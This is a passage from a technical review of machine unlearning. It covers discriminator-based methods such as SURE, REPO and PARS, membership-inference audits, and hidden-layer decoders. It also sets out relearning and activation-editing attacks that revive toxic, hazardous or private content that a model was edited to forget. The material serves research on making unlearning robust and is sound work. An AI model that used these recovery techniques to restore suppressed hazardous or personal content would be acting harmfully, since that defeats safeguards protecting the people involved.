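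After the network was trained to forget a random 10% of CIFAR-10, it classified 93.5% of those images correctly, close to the control's 92.3%. This similarity overstates how well it forgot them, because its accuracy on unseen test images had fallen to 89.4%, compared with 92.9% for the control. The edited network was still 4.1 percentage points more accurate on the images it was meant to forget than on unseen ones, while the control was 0.6 points less accurate on them. Di and colleagues acknowledge that the losses on the two sets of images remained distinguishable.

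*Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning* (2024) similarly combines a module that performs the unlearning with one that makes membership harder to infer.

### Testing with a relative of the training adversary

A test favors these methods when it resembles the discriminator used in training. Sharma and colleagues tested their network with newly trained attackers that used whether its answer was right, its confidence, and two measures of how spread out its probabilities were. The original attacker could have calculated all of these from the probabilities and label it received. The new attackers' failure shows that the network did more than exploit one attacker's mistakes, but it provides little evidence about the hidden layers.

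Di and colleagues also evaluated one network with an attack from another paper. The attack scored 18.4% on the edited network and 17.4% on the control, so the result didn't depend on their own auditor. But this attack is also a form of membership inference, which doesn't test for dog features in a middle layer.

An attack can also seriously expose a few people even when its average accuracy is close to chance. The auditor was right 52.0% of the time on the edited CIFAR-10 network and 50.7% on the control. An attacker that recognised 4% of the forgotten images with certainty and called everything else unseen would also be right 52% of the time, but it would expose 200 photographs in a forget set of 5,000. Di and colleagues note this general problem with averages. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2025) addresses other pitfalls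 of scoring unlearning by membership attacks.

Chance accuracy isn't always the right target either. When Di and colleagues removed an entire class, their auditor could separate its images from the test images 99.4% of the time, even on the retrained control. The forget set contained one kind of object while the test set contained a mixture, so any network with useful features would respond to them differently. Training the network until this auditor could only guess would have moved it away from the control.

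### SURE: a discriminator on the representation

Sepahvand and colleagues (2025) give the discriminator the network's representation instead of its outputs. Their method, SURE (selective unlearning via representation erasure), applies Ganin and colleagues' domain adaptation method to different groups. The network is a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Its last layer predicts the class, and everything before that layer serves as the feature extractor. The discriminator is a new two-layer network.

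Training combines two objectives:

average classification loss on the retain set

λ × (average discriminator loss on forget images + average discriminator loss on unseen images)

The second objective uses gradient reversal. The unseen images come from a validation set with the same distribution as the forget set, and they don't need labels. The discriminator starts from random weights, while the rest of the network starts from its trained weights.

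Both groups pass through the network being updated, whereas Chen and colleagues' method takes its target from a frozen copy. The network could therefore fool the discriminator partly by making unseen images look more like memorised ones. The discriminator's loss doesn't distinguish this from forgetting, which is one reason to compare the result with a retrained control.

Sepahvand and colleagues tested three kinds of request. Random forgetting removes images from any class (1,000 in the main experiment). Partial-class forgetting removes some images of one class, usually 100 of the 5,000 training photographs of dogs. Full-class forgetting removes all 5,000.

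The table gives the percentage-point difference in accuracy between each edited network and the retrained control for partial-class forgetting. Each figure is an average over five runs with different forget sets, followed by the spread between runs. L1-sparse continues training on the retain set while pushing many weights towards zero. SCRUB trains the network to match the original's outputs on the retain set and differ from them on the forget set. The last method trains the network on the forget set with random labels.

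| Images | SURE | L1-sparse | SCRUB | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | 0.46 ± 0.10 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 1.50 ± 0.64 | 7.82 ± 2.09 |
| Forget set | 1.0 ± 0.63 | 3.0 ± 1.10 | 2.0 ± 2.53 | 4.2 ± 2.56 |
| Test set | 0.34 ± 0.27 | 0.62 ± 0.26 | 1.26 ± 0.30 | 0.40 ± 0.21 |
| Test images of the affected class | 0.84 ± 0.28 | 2.04 ± 1.57 | 1.68 ± 1.15 | 2.34 ± 1.56 |

SURE came closest to the control on everything except the retain set, but the differences are small. In a forget set of 100 images, a gap of 1.0 is one image, and the spreads for SURE and SCRUB overlap. The gaps are absolute values, so a network that was too accurate on the forgotten images can have the same gap as one that wasn't accurate enough.

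These figures come from the best epoch (pass through the data) in each run. Averaged over the best five epochs, SURE's gap on the forget set rose to 2.52 ± 1.2, compared with 3.0 ± 1.46 for L1-sparse and 3.88 ± 2.57 for SCRUB. The stopping point therefore matters about as much as the choice among these methods.

SURE also did best overall in most of the tests on two other image datasets. On a small vision transformer, SURE and L1-sparse performed more similarly, and for class forgetting SURE did better on four of seven measures. Its main drawback is that it needs more updates than its rivals, especially for random forgetting. Sepahvand and colleagues suggest using a separate discriminator for each class to reduce the number of updates. That should also prevent the mismatch that Long and colleagues warned about in domain adaptation. In unlearning, the mismatch would be a forgotten dog image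 whose representation matches those of unseen cat images.

### Scrambled images

An ordinary photograph of a dog is a poor test of memory, because a network can label it correctly after learning from photographs of other dogs. Sepahvand and colleagues therefore replaced 50 of the 1,000 images in a forget set with completely scrambled images, called canaries, before training the original network. Nothing in a canary indicates its label, so the network can only label it correctly by memorising it. After unlearning, SURE was closer to the control than the other methods on every accuracy measure.

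In these experiments, a canary's label is the nearest equivalent to the woman's postcode, since other examples don't help to predict it. But this test measures only the network's answers, so although the network gave the memorised labels less often, traces of them could still remain in the weights.

The choice of unseen images also matters. If none were scrambled, the discriminator could recognise a canary by its strange appearance, and training would push the network to represent it like an ordinary photograph. A control trained without canaries would not be pushed to do this.

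### Comparing representations and weights with the control

Sepahvand and colleagues tested SURE's representations as well as its outputs. They ran two membership attacks using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each image according to the images with the most similar representations. One attack learned to separate forget images from test images. The other learned to separate training images from test images in general, and then classified the forget set. SURE brought each attack's accuracy closer to its accuracy on the control than any other method did.

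This is a better check than repeating the discriminator's own test, because a nearest-neighbour classifier can pick up irregular patterns that a two-layer network might miss, but it still examines the same layer the discriminator read. The forget sets also had only ten images each, so a single image changes the attack's success rate on a set by ten percentage points. In random forgetting, the ordinary attacks on the outputs worked equally badly against all the networks, including the control, so resistance to them there isn't evidence that the unlearning worked.

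The comparison of weights depends less on the training adversary. Sepahvand and colleagues used the matching algorithm Git Re-Basin to put the edited network's neurons in the same order as the control's, then measured the distance between the two networks' weights in the second-to-last layer. Across methods, networks with weights closer to the control's also tended to be closer to it in accuracy and resistance to attack. SURE had the smallest average gap on those two measures and the second-smallest distance in weights, after L1-sparse.

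Distance can be misleading here because L1-sparse shrinks weights. For example, two weight vectors of length 1 at right angles are √2, or about 1.41, apart. Halving one of them reduces the distance to 1.12 without making their directions any more similar. This effect may partly explain why L1-sparse ranks first. SURE doesn't include the L1 penalty, so its result is harder to explain this way.

Even so, a small distance is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two controls would be if they started from different random weights. The comparison also covers only one layer, and earlier layers could still hold information about the forget set. It does answer the objection that SURE only defeats attackers like its own discriminator, but it does not measure how quickly the model could relearn the forgotten images.

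### Forgetting a photograph without forgetting dogs

Making a photograph look unseen is a reasonable privacy goal. If a hospital trains a classifier only on patients with a certain disease, showing that someone's scan was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. That person has reason to hide the scan's use in training, even if the classifier can still interpret it perfectly.

A developer can't remove a skill by making an edited network match a retrained one. The retrained control used by Sharma and colleagues classified 94.2% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images correctly, although it was never trained on them. An edited network that matches this control will do the same, so it can still recognise dogs after forgetting the examples.

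SURE can even improve a skill. In one experiment, Sepahvand and colleagues swapped the labels on 1% of the training images of aeroplanes and cars, then used SURE to make the network forget those images. Afterwards, the network labelled about 88% of them correctly. It had learned what aeroplanes and cars look like from the correctly labelled images, and removing the influence of the mislabelled ones let it apply what it had learned.

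Full-class forgetting is different because the control was never trained on an image labelled "dog" and so never predicts that class. The pressure to match this behaviour must come from the retain loss, which covers only the other nine classes and so penalises any probability the network assigns to "dog". The discriminator doesn't provide it, because it compares training dogs with unseen dogs, and a network that recognised both equally well would fool it completely. Sharma and colleagues found the discriminator unnecessary for most of this task and turned it off after 30 updates, because forgetting a class was easier than keeping the network accurate on everything else.

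Never answering "dog" is also weak evidence that a network has lost the ability to recognise dogs. Jang and colleagues, who didn't test SURE, included a network that was pretrained on a large general image collection and then retrained without birds. It labelled no birds correctly, but when they inserted amplified bird features from the original model, its accuracy rose to as much as 99.6%. They conclude that the features survived from pretraining, whose data was never part of the forget set.

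Changing the comparison group can make unlearning target the skill of classifying images. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) applies gradient reversal to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using a discriminator that separates the features of real pictures from those of random noise. A network that treated a photograph of a dog like an unseen dog could still classify it, but not if it treated the photograph exactly like noise.

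The two goals are closer for the postcode. Nobody can guess the second half of the woman's postcode from general knowledge, so a model that treated every word of her page as unseen would predict it poorly. But an attacker that receives only the average loss over the page could easily fail to detect that a model knows the postcode. There are about 4,000 possible second halves, so if all are equally likely, knowing the right one lowers the total loss by at most about 8.3 nats. On a page of 1,000 tokens, that is only 0.008 nats per token, far less than the ordinary difference between pages.

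## Unlearning with a discriminator in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per picture, so a discriminator has to act at each step. Two methods from 2026 do this. REPO trains the model against a discriminator that predicts whether text is toxic, and PARS trains it against decoders meant to produce the forbidden answers.

### REPO: matching toxic text to benign text

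Sepahvand and colleagues designed REPO (representation erasure-based preference optimization) to make language models less abusive. They train on 24,576 prompts from Wikipedia sentences, each with two continuations. For the benign one, a language model always picks its most probable next token, a procedure called greedy decoding. For the toxic one, a toxicity classifier steers the model's choices. One update has four steps:

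1. The model reads the prompt followed by the benign continuation, and separately the prompt followed by the toxic one.
2. The discriminator, a network with 16 hidden units, receives each token's representation from the last transformer block and estimates the probability that it comes from the toxic text.
3. The discriminator's weights move to lower its loss.
4. The language model's weights move to raise that loss, through a gradient reversal layer, while a second term keeps the model's predictions on benign text close to those of the original model.

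The language model therefore minimises

α × anchor − (1 − α) × discriminator's loss

The anchor is the KL divergence between the original and edited models' next-token probabilities, averaged over the tokens of the prompt and the benign continuation. The GPT-2 experiments use α = 0.2, which gives the discriminator's loss four times the weight of the anchor, although the appendix defines α the other way round.

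### Why the toxic side moves

The discriminator's loss treats the two groups alike, so the model could fool the discriminator by changing either group or both, as with SURE on image classifiers. The anchor penalises only changes to the benign group, so it favours changing the other group.

Suppose a benign representation starts at b = 0 and a toxic one at t = 2, and let ½(t − b)² be a simplified loss for matching them. Gradient descent moves both equally, and they meet at 1. Now add an anchor term, ½kb², which penalizes moving b away from 0. For any positive k, the total loss is lowest only when b and t are both 0, so t moves all the way to b's starting point. The size of k affects how far b moves before returning to 0. In a real network, the same weights process both kinds of text, so the two representations can't move this independently.

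It also matters where unlearning moves the representations of forbidden text. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) draws them towards nearby representations that the model already uses on the retain set, whereas RMU pushes them towards a random direction. The paper reports that its method preserves more of the model's ability on harmless questions close to the forbidden topic than strong alternatives do at a similar level of general ability.

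At the end of the prompt, the model has not yet read any continuation, so its representation is the same whichever one follows, and the discriminator can't distinguish between them. REPO's anchor also covers this position and holds the next-token probabilities at their original values. If the anchor worked perfectly, the first token after a training prompt would be toxic as often as before, and REPO could change only what the model writes once a toxic token has appeared.

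This fits what Sepahvand and colleagues found when they compared GPT-2 Small's representations of a sample text before and after training. Almost all the large changes were at the toxic tokens, and the representations of neighbouring tokens changed very little.

This may be acceptable for toxic text, where stopping after one rude word achieves most of the goal, but it would be a serious flaw for the woman's address. After "She lives at", the original model gives a high probability to the start of her real address, and a perfect anchor would preserve that probability. The company would have to leave the last token of the prompt out of the anchor, or use a reference model that doesn't give her real address a high probability.

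### Toxicity before and after relearning

Sepahvand and colleagues tested REPO on GPT-2 Small and Medium (2019) and on Gemma 2B. They compared it with four other methods. NPO (negative preference optimization) lowers the probability of toxic text relative to the original model. DPO (direct preference optimization) raises the probability of each benign continuation relative to its toxic counterpart. RMU and circuit breakers disrupt the representations of toxic text.

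The table gives average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts designed to provoke abuse. Perspective API, an automated tool, estimates the probability that a reader would find each continuation toxic. Before editing, GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513 and Gemma 2B scored 0.486. To test relearning, Sepahvand and colleagues trained each edited model for three passes on ten toxic examples, and averaged the results of three runs with different examples.

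| Method | GPT-2 Medium, edited | GPT-2 Medium, relearned | Gemma 2B, edited | Gemma 2B, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.439 | 0.461 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.356 | 0.579 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.412 | 0.402 |

Models trained with REPO were the least toxic both before and after relearning. On GPT-2 Medium, REPO's lead was small at first but grew with relearning, which restored 29% of the toxicity that REPO had removed, compared with 46% for DPO and 52% for NPO. On Gemma, relearning restored 15% for REPO and 25% for DPO. The pattern was similar but weaker on new prompts from PairToxicity, the training dataset. There, REPO lowered GPT-2 Medium's toxicity from 0.281 to 0.116, and relearning raised it to 0.169. With NPO, it fell to 0.143 and rose to 0.202 after relearning.

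A rise in forbidden content after relearning isn't necessarily a revival of old knowledge. Relearning on ten examples made the circuit-breaker version of GPT-2 Medium more toxic than the original model, so the examples must also have taught or encouraged toxicity that the original didn't show.

Fine-tuning on benign text, which could undo an unstable edit without teaching anything toxic, raised REPO's score on GPT-2 Medium only from 0.206 to 0.207. (The paper gives the number of benign examples as 1,000 in the main text but 100 in the appendix, and attributes the 0.207 to PairToxicity in the discussion but to RealToxicityPrompts in the results table.) Prompts optimised to make the edited model's representations resemble the original's raised REPO's score only to 0.208 but raised DPO's from 0.224 to 0.660.

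Another test is more informative about deletion because it involves no training. At each transformer block, Sepahvand and colleagues computed the average difference between the original and edited models' activations on toxic text, then removed that direction from the edited model's activations as it ran. On GPT-2 Medium, REPO's toxicity score rose from 0.206 to 0.308, slightly more than it did after relearning. DPO's rose from 0.224 to 0.315, so REPO's advantage almost vanished. Since the test neither changed the weights nor showed the model new toxic text, the edited weights must still have held the ability to produce the extra toxicity, and part of REPO's effect on this model was an offset in the activations that hid it. On Gemma, the same test had almost no effect, raising the score only from 0.215 to 0.217.

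REPO did little other damage to the models. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 41.8% before REPO and 42.2% after. On GPT-2 Small, REPO raised perplexity on toxic continuations from 18.1 to 70.8. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a higher value means the model assigns the text a lower probability. After RMU, perplexity was 2,080, and the model responded to toxic prompts with largely unintelligible text.

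### Which parts of REPO matter

Sepahvand and colleagues also varied the training objective on GPT-2 Small. The SURE-style version uses the loss from their earlier work on image classifiers.

| Training | Toxicity, PairToxicity | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity, WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.282 | 0.512 | 28.0 |
| Benign text only, ordinary loss | 0.237 | 0.445 | 45.8 |
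| SURE-style loss | 0.202 | 0.375 | 34.0 |
| REPO, one-layer discriminator | 0.136 | 0.240 | 28.3 |
| REPO, two-layer discriminator | 0.102 | 0.191 | 28.2 |

Training on benign text alone damaged the model most, probably because the benign continuations were decoded greedily. Every token in them was some model's most probable token, so the ordinary loss rewards making the most probable token nearly certain. If the original model gave that token a probability of 0.4, this loss pushes the probability towards 1, whereas REPO's anchor keeps it at 0.4. The anchor therefore probably accounts for much of REPO's advantage in perplexity over the SURE-style loss. The two methods differ in both the anchor and the adversarial part, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributes to the drop in toxicity.

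The one-layer discriminator, a linear classifier, achieved 85% of the two-layer version's reduction on RealToxicityPrompts. The extra layer helped, with almost no downside. Sepahvand and colleagues didn't try a larger discriminator, so it's unclear whether 16 hidden units are enough.

They also tried giving the discriminator averages over segments of text instead of single tokens. This spread the changes in the model's representations over many tokens and worsened the trade-off between toxicity and general ability. The changes spread because the discriminator can react only to the average, so if one word in a segment of eight is toxic, all eight representations receive the same push. With single tokens, the discriminator can direct most of the push at the toxic word.

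### No new probe after training

Sepahvand and colleagues say REPO removes the features a classifier could use to decode toxicity. The obvious test is to freeze the finished model and train a new classifier on its representations, as Elazar and Goldberg did with theirs. The paper doesn't include this test in its main experiments or appendices.

The study uses a linear probe only on the original model, to find a direction associated with toxicity. Sepahvand and colleagues then measured how much each method changed the activations of neurons aligned with that direction, and REPO changed them far more than DPO or NPO. A large change can still leave the information intact. For example, rotating a representation can change every coordinate, yet a new probe can recover the label just as accurately.

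The discriminator received only the last block's representations, and REPO changed the later layers much more than the earlier ones. If a probe could detect toxicity in a layer before training, it should still be able to do so if that layer hardly changed. The evidence for REPO therefore concerns the model's behaviour under several kinds of pressure. This evidence is useful to a company, but it doesn't establish that the toxicity label can no longer be read from the model's representations.

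A new probe is even more necessary when the old one doesn't change during training. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, train a probe to separate harmful from harmless text in the original model, using both normal and slightly perturbed representations. They then freeze the probe and train the language model until the probe classifies forbidden text as harmless. The goal is to force a jailbreak to move a representation further. But the loss keeps falling as the probe becomes more confident that the text is harmless, so it rewards moving forbidden text deeper into the harmless region than ordinary harmless text. A new probe could use that difference to identify the forbidden text again.

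### Opponents that read the content

All these discriminators predict a label. In *Align-then-Unlearn*, Spohn, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model against a module that predicts the meaning of the next few tokens, represented as a vector from a separate text encoder. The module has six layers and reads the language model's hidden representations. To remove knowledge of Stephen King, they compute the vector for his name and train the language model until the module's predictions no longer resemble it. The language model soon learns to evade the frozen module, so they retrain the module on the changed representations and repeat.

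Across 15 such targets, the average accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 47.4% to 15.3% on questions about the target. With prompts designed to get around the unlearning, it fell from 55.8% to 25.9%. Accuracy at filling in blanks about related subjects also fell, from 56.2% to 41.5%, while the MMLU score stayed the same. Spohn and colleagues warn that playing the game to its end would remove every signal that helps predict the target, including signals needed for other concepts. They recommend stopping early, which means a retrained module might still recover some information about the target.

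To measure what forbidden content an edited model still holds, Reisizadeh and colleagues freeze the model and train a separate decoder for each layer, as an adversary that generates answers to questions about that content. Each decoder is a matrix that turns a representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It has the same form as the model's own last step and starts as a copy of it. They train the decoders on 80% of the questions and test them on the other 20%. A decoder generates its answer one token at a time, and the frozen model takes each token as input to compute the representation for the next.

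They applied this to three benchmarks. TOFU consists of questions about 200 invented authors, 20 of whom the model must forget. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides news articles and tests both word-for-word recall and knowledge of facts. The third benchmark covers hazardous biology. On all three, decoders recovered content that mostly did not appear in the models' outputs. On the news articles, several methods almost eliminated word-for-word repetition in the output, but decoders at several layers still reproduced a significant amount of the text.

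The biology benchmark also showed how much results depend on how the representation is tested. RMU had done well in earlier tests, which used linear probes to answer multiple-choice questions from its hidden layers. It also had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy in its output, 31.2%, compared with 41.6% and 42.5% for two versions of NPO. But it leaked more than either version under the generative decoders. A model can fail a multiple-choice question just by misranking four options at one position, so the correct answer may still be readable as text.

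The new decoders are also linear, since each one multiplies the representation by a matrix. They are stronger because they learn the content instead of a choice among letters, and because the frozen model processes each token they output. They could miss an answer stored in a nonlinear form, like the exclusive-or pattern.

The results could also overestimate how much content the edited model kept. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so if Reisizadeh and colleagues split the questions at random, most authors appear in both the training and the test questions. A decoder that learns from one answer that an author writes about leadership can guess that another answer mentions leadership. It's hard to tell how much of the recovered content came from the edited model without training the same decoders on a model that never saw text about these authors. The news example from the earlier theorem,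 where a decoder produced the correct year of a stag party, is harder to explain this way, but it is a single case.

### PARS: training against the decoders

PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression) turns the decoders into training opponents. The model minimises

forget loss + α × retain loss − β × average decoder loss

The forget loss is the one from NPO, and the retain loss is the ordinary next-token loss. A low decoder loss means the decoder can read the forget set from the hidden layers, so subtracting this loss rewards the model for making the text unreadable. Reisizadeh and colleagues use decoders at layers 8, 10, 12 and 14 of a one-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model for TOFU, and at layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 of Llama 2 for the news articles. The decoders added about two hours to training runs that had taken one or two hours.

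In the ideal version, each decoder reaches its optimum after every change to the model. Its loss then cannot exceed that of predicting each token from its overall frequency, because a decoder with a constant term can do this while ignoring the representation. When the loss reaches this limit, the V-information about the next token is zero for linear decoders at those layers. If the decoders have not fully adapted to the model's changes, their loss can exceed the limit, just as an ordinary discriminator's loss can exceed that of guessing.

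Two features of this objective make it an imprecise way to remove a fact. First, the decoder loss counts every token in the forget set, so the objective rewards making "the" unreadable as much as making a digit of the postcode unreadable. Second, the objective fits and scores the decoders on the same text. A decoder for Llama 2 has about 131 million weights, so it may partly memorise the forget set even if the representations do no more than differ from one another. The probing study avoids this by testing on other questions.

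The table shows the results on the news articles. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with the true text or answer. Relearning consisted of 75 updates on part of the forget set.

| Method | Word for word, edited | Word for word, relearned | Facts, edited | Facts, relearned | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – | 55.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 41.8 |
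| SURE (saliency) | 0.0 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 49.5 | 40.7 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 41.7 |

SURE in this table stands for "saliency-based unlearning with a large learning rate", which *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) introduced. It is unrelated to the discriminator-based method for image classifiers with the same name. It updates only the weights with large gradients, to prevent knowledge from returning when someone rounds the weights to save memory. NPO with SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) also searches for small weight changes that would undo the unlearning, and trains the model to withstand them.

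PARS looked no better than its rivals before relearning, but clearly better afterwards. After relearning, its word-for-word score was 35% lower than SAM's and its score for facts was 10% lower. Reisizadeh and colleagues put these reductions at 61% and 19% in their introduction and discussion, but their table doesn't support those figures.

The claims for TOFU have the same problem. The paper describes PARS as achieving "perfect" forgetting there, but the table shows that the edited model still answered 13.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 26.7% for the original model and 18.6% for NPO. The paper also claims an 82.7% reduction in a measure called leak@64, but the table shows a fall from 84.3 to 73.7, which is a 13% reduction.

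The 35% reduction is still the best evidence that removing readable content from hidden layers makes relearning harder, but it didn't carry over to TOFU. After relearning, the PARS and NPO models both answered 20.4% of the questions correctly. PARS had started lower, so its accuracy rose 7.4 points during relearning, while NPO's rose 1.8.

The scores after relearning cover the whole forget set, including the part used for relearning, so they combine revived knowledge with new learning. On the news articles, relearning raised word-for-word recall for GradDiff, a simple baseline, from 22.5 to 73.2. The original model scored 56.3, so some of that gain must come from new learning.

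### What repeated sampling reveals

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the leak measure to capture what a user could extract by asking repeatedly. Most tests score only the model's most probable answer, whereas leak@k draws k answers at random from the model's probabilities and takes the highest score among them. On TOFU, where each answer is right or wrong, leak@k is the probability that at least one of the k answers is right, averaged over the questions. If each random answer has a 2% chance of being right, the probability that at least one of 64 is right is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or 73%.

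The 2025 study also tested a model retrained without the data on the 20 authors, a control that the PARS experiments lack. This control answered 56.5% of the questions correctly at least once in 64 attempts. It had never read about the authors, but some answers, such as what kind of books someone writes, are easy to guess. The original model scored nearly the same in both studies (84.4% and 84.3%), so the comparison with PARS is reasonable. PARS scored 73.7%, a little over a third of the way from the original model's score to the control's.

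An edited model can also score below the control. In the same study, Reisizadeh and colleagues present RULE, a method that collects the edited model's own leaked answers and adds them to the forget set. With RULE, leak@64 was 2.9%. A model that avoids correct answers this reliably behaves differently from one that doesn't know them.

### A membership score of −104.6

PARS may have overshot in a similar way. Reisizadeh and colleagues ran a membership test on TOFU in which a lower score is supposed to mean better forgetting. The original model scored −1.8, and the other methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3. PARS scored −104.6, which the paper presents as a success.

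The test is Min-K%++, which *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) describes as a refinement of an earlier membership test. For each token in the text, it calculates

score = (log p − μ) / σ

where p is the probability that the model gave to that token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. The result for a text is the average over its lowest-scoring tokens, in this case the lowest 40%.

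If the model assigns probability to only two tokens, p to the correct one and 1 − p to another, the score simplifies to −√((1 − p)/p). A score of −1.8 then corresponds to p = 0.24, and a score of −104.6 corresponds to p = 0.00009. A model that had never been trained on the text would be uncertain about many tokens, but nothing would lead it to assign the correct ones probabilities so close to zero.

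The average doesn't show how common this was. In the two-token case, a token with a probability of one in a hundred million scores −10,000. If one in a hundred averaged tokens were like that and the rest scored about −5, the average would be close to −105. However common such tokens were, training made at least part of the forget set extremely improbable. This could result from an incentive to mispredict every token, combined with decoders that may lag behind, but the study doesn't test that explanation.

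PARS kept its accuracy on questions about the other authors (34.7%, compared with 30.9% for the original), so the model hadn't broken down generally. If comparable unseen text scores near −3, an attacker could find traces of unlearning just by looking for text with far lower scores. This would be the Streisand effect that Golatkar and colleagues described.

A better target is the score of a retrained control. *EvoMU* (2026) describes how the MUSE benchmark does this. It first measures how well a membership test separates the forget set from unseen text, as an AUC, and then calculates

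(AUC of edited model − AUC of control) / AUC of control

The best result is zero. If the control has an AUC of 0.5 and the edited model has 0.1, the result is −0.8, which is bad because reversing the test gives an AUC of 0.9. No AUC or control score is available for PARS on TOFU, so the overshoot is likely but unproven.

### From toxic style to facts

REPO and PARS have different targets, so success at one wouldn't imply success at the other. REPO's discriminator classifies tokens as coming from toxic or benign text. In the earlier example with four postcodes, it could do no better than chance, while one of PARS's decoders could learn to write out each postcode. PARS's decoders suit the woman's request better, but they read only four layers, and only linearly. A new decoder reading layer 28 of the PARS model produced nonsense instead of the year of the stag party, but PARS had trained against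 that layer.

For toxicity, the label is much closer to what the company wants to remove. Abuse is a style shared by thousands of examples, and a model that can't tell toxic tokens from benign ones has trouble sustaining that style. REPO can also generalise because toxic texts have features in common. It trained on continuations of Wikipedia sentences and reduced toxicity on very different prompts. The second halves of postcodes have no shared feature that sets some apart from others. A discriminator could learn to recognise the format of an address, but the model could then lose the ability to write addresses in general, which the company doesn't want.

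Relearning is also harder to interpret for toxicity than for facts. Even a model never trained on abusive text might pick up some of the style from ten toxic examples, because they demonstrate the whole style. For facts, Deeb and Roger's test can distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning, since a model can't work out an eleventh postcode from ten others.

For the same reason, REPO's resistance to relearning is weak evidence that it would delete facts. The model may have lost the abusive style, or training may have left the weights in a state from which abuse is slow to learn. Sepahvand and colleagues present toxicity as a first demonstration and expect the method to work for memorised data too, since it needs only a binary discriminator. Applying REPO to TOFU and then training the generative decoders on the finished model would test this.

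## Attempts to bring the content back

If a model has stopped giving out a postcode, and a little further training on data without the postcode makes it give the postcode again, the weights must have held it all along. Relearning tests rely on this inference, which applies to any unlearning method. REPO and PARS slowed relearning in some tests, but most of the evidence comes from methods without a discriminator, such as gradient ascent, which trains the model to assign a low probability to the forget set.

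### Separating recovery from new learning

The inference fails if the new data could have taught the content afresh, which is why Deeb and Roger train on some facts and test on others. Suppose the company has unlearned the postcodes of 100 people. The test then has four steps:

1. Put 80 people in a training group and 20 in a test group, so that nobody could work out one group's postcodes from the other's.
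2. Train the edited model on the postcodes of the training group.
3. Ask the model for the postcodes of the test group.
4. Compare its score with the original model's score and with guessing.

The last step gives the share of the lost knowledge that came back:

share recovered = (score after relearning − guessing) / (original score − guessing)

On multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing scores 25%. If the original model scored 85% and the relearned one scores 70%, the relearned model has regained 45 of the original's 60 percentage points above guessing, or 75%.

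Training on 80 of the 100 unlearned postcodes can revive the other 20 if unlearning made a change that affects all of them, such as teaching the model to avoid giving addresses. Training on the 80 reverses that change, so the model can again output whatever its weights still store about the other 20 people. If unlearning had removed every postcode from the weights, the model's answers for those 20 would be only guesses. This test can miss content that unlearning hid separately for each person, because reviving one postcode would then not revive the others.

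Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe two early results in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. Deeb and Roger found that training a model on an unrelated subject such as chemistry could undo its unlearning of the business questions in MMLU. In another experiment from 2024, Shengyuan Hu, Yiwei Fu and others made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then trained it on generic descriptions of the characters. The model reproduced the passage, which the descriptions didn't include. Researchers call this benign relearning because the new training data looks harmless.

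### Shared sentence structure

Yoon and colleagues found evidence against one explanation for the Harry Potter result, that the content came back because the new text was about the same subject. A benchmark called BLUR had seemed to support that explanation, because text closer to the forgotten subject revived more of it. But the closely related training sets were also larger, so the models trained on them received more updates. BLUR also measured recovery after a single pass through each set, although recovery rises and falls during training. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every set for the same number of updates and recorded the highest score along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter benchmark, even "lorem ipsum" filler text revived about as much as text about Harry Potter did.

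The researchers then tested how relearning was affected by training on text that shared the test questions' subject or their sentence structure. They used models that had unlearned 10 of the 200 invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. The test questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. Another contained questions that asked for the full names of different authors in the same wording as the test.

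After 50 updates of gradient ascent, relearning on questions about the same authors never brought the names back, however long it lasted. Relearning on questions about other authors brought the names back within a few updates, and in models unlearned with SCRUB it restored them completely. This is good evidence that the names had remained in the weights, because the relearning set contained only other people's names and only an exact full name counted as correct.

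To explain the result, Yoon and colleagues split each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is") and a keyword (the name itself). During unlearning, the loss on the template rose relative to the loss on the name. Suppose the original model produces the template with probability 0.9 and then the right name with probability 0.9, so the whole answer has probability 0.81. Unlearning cuts the first probability to 0.001 but the second only to 0.6. The probability of the whole answer falls to 0.0006, so the name appears to be gone. Training on other authors restores the template's probability to 0.9, which raises the probability of the whole answer to 0.54, although the probability of the name given the template is still 0.6.

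Their remedy is to paraphrase the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, so that no single template accounts for most of the change. After 50 updates of gradient ascent on the paraphrased questions, the names did not return during relearning. The method also suppressed the names in fewer updates and did less damage. The model's average score on the authors it should remember was 0.31 out of 1, compared with 0.16 without paraphrasing, though both scores are poor. The relearning questions kept their original wording, so a stricter test would vary their wording too.

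A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could reject training data that mentions the woman. But a customer's ordinary list of names and addresses would pass that filter, and it might have the same structure as the page the model unlearned.

### Postcodes recovered without training

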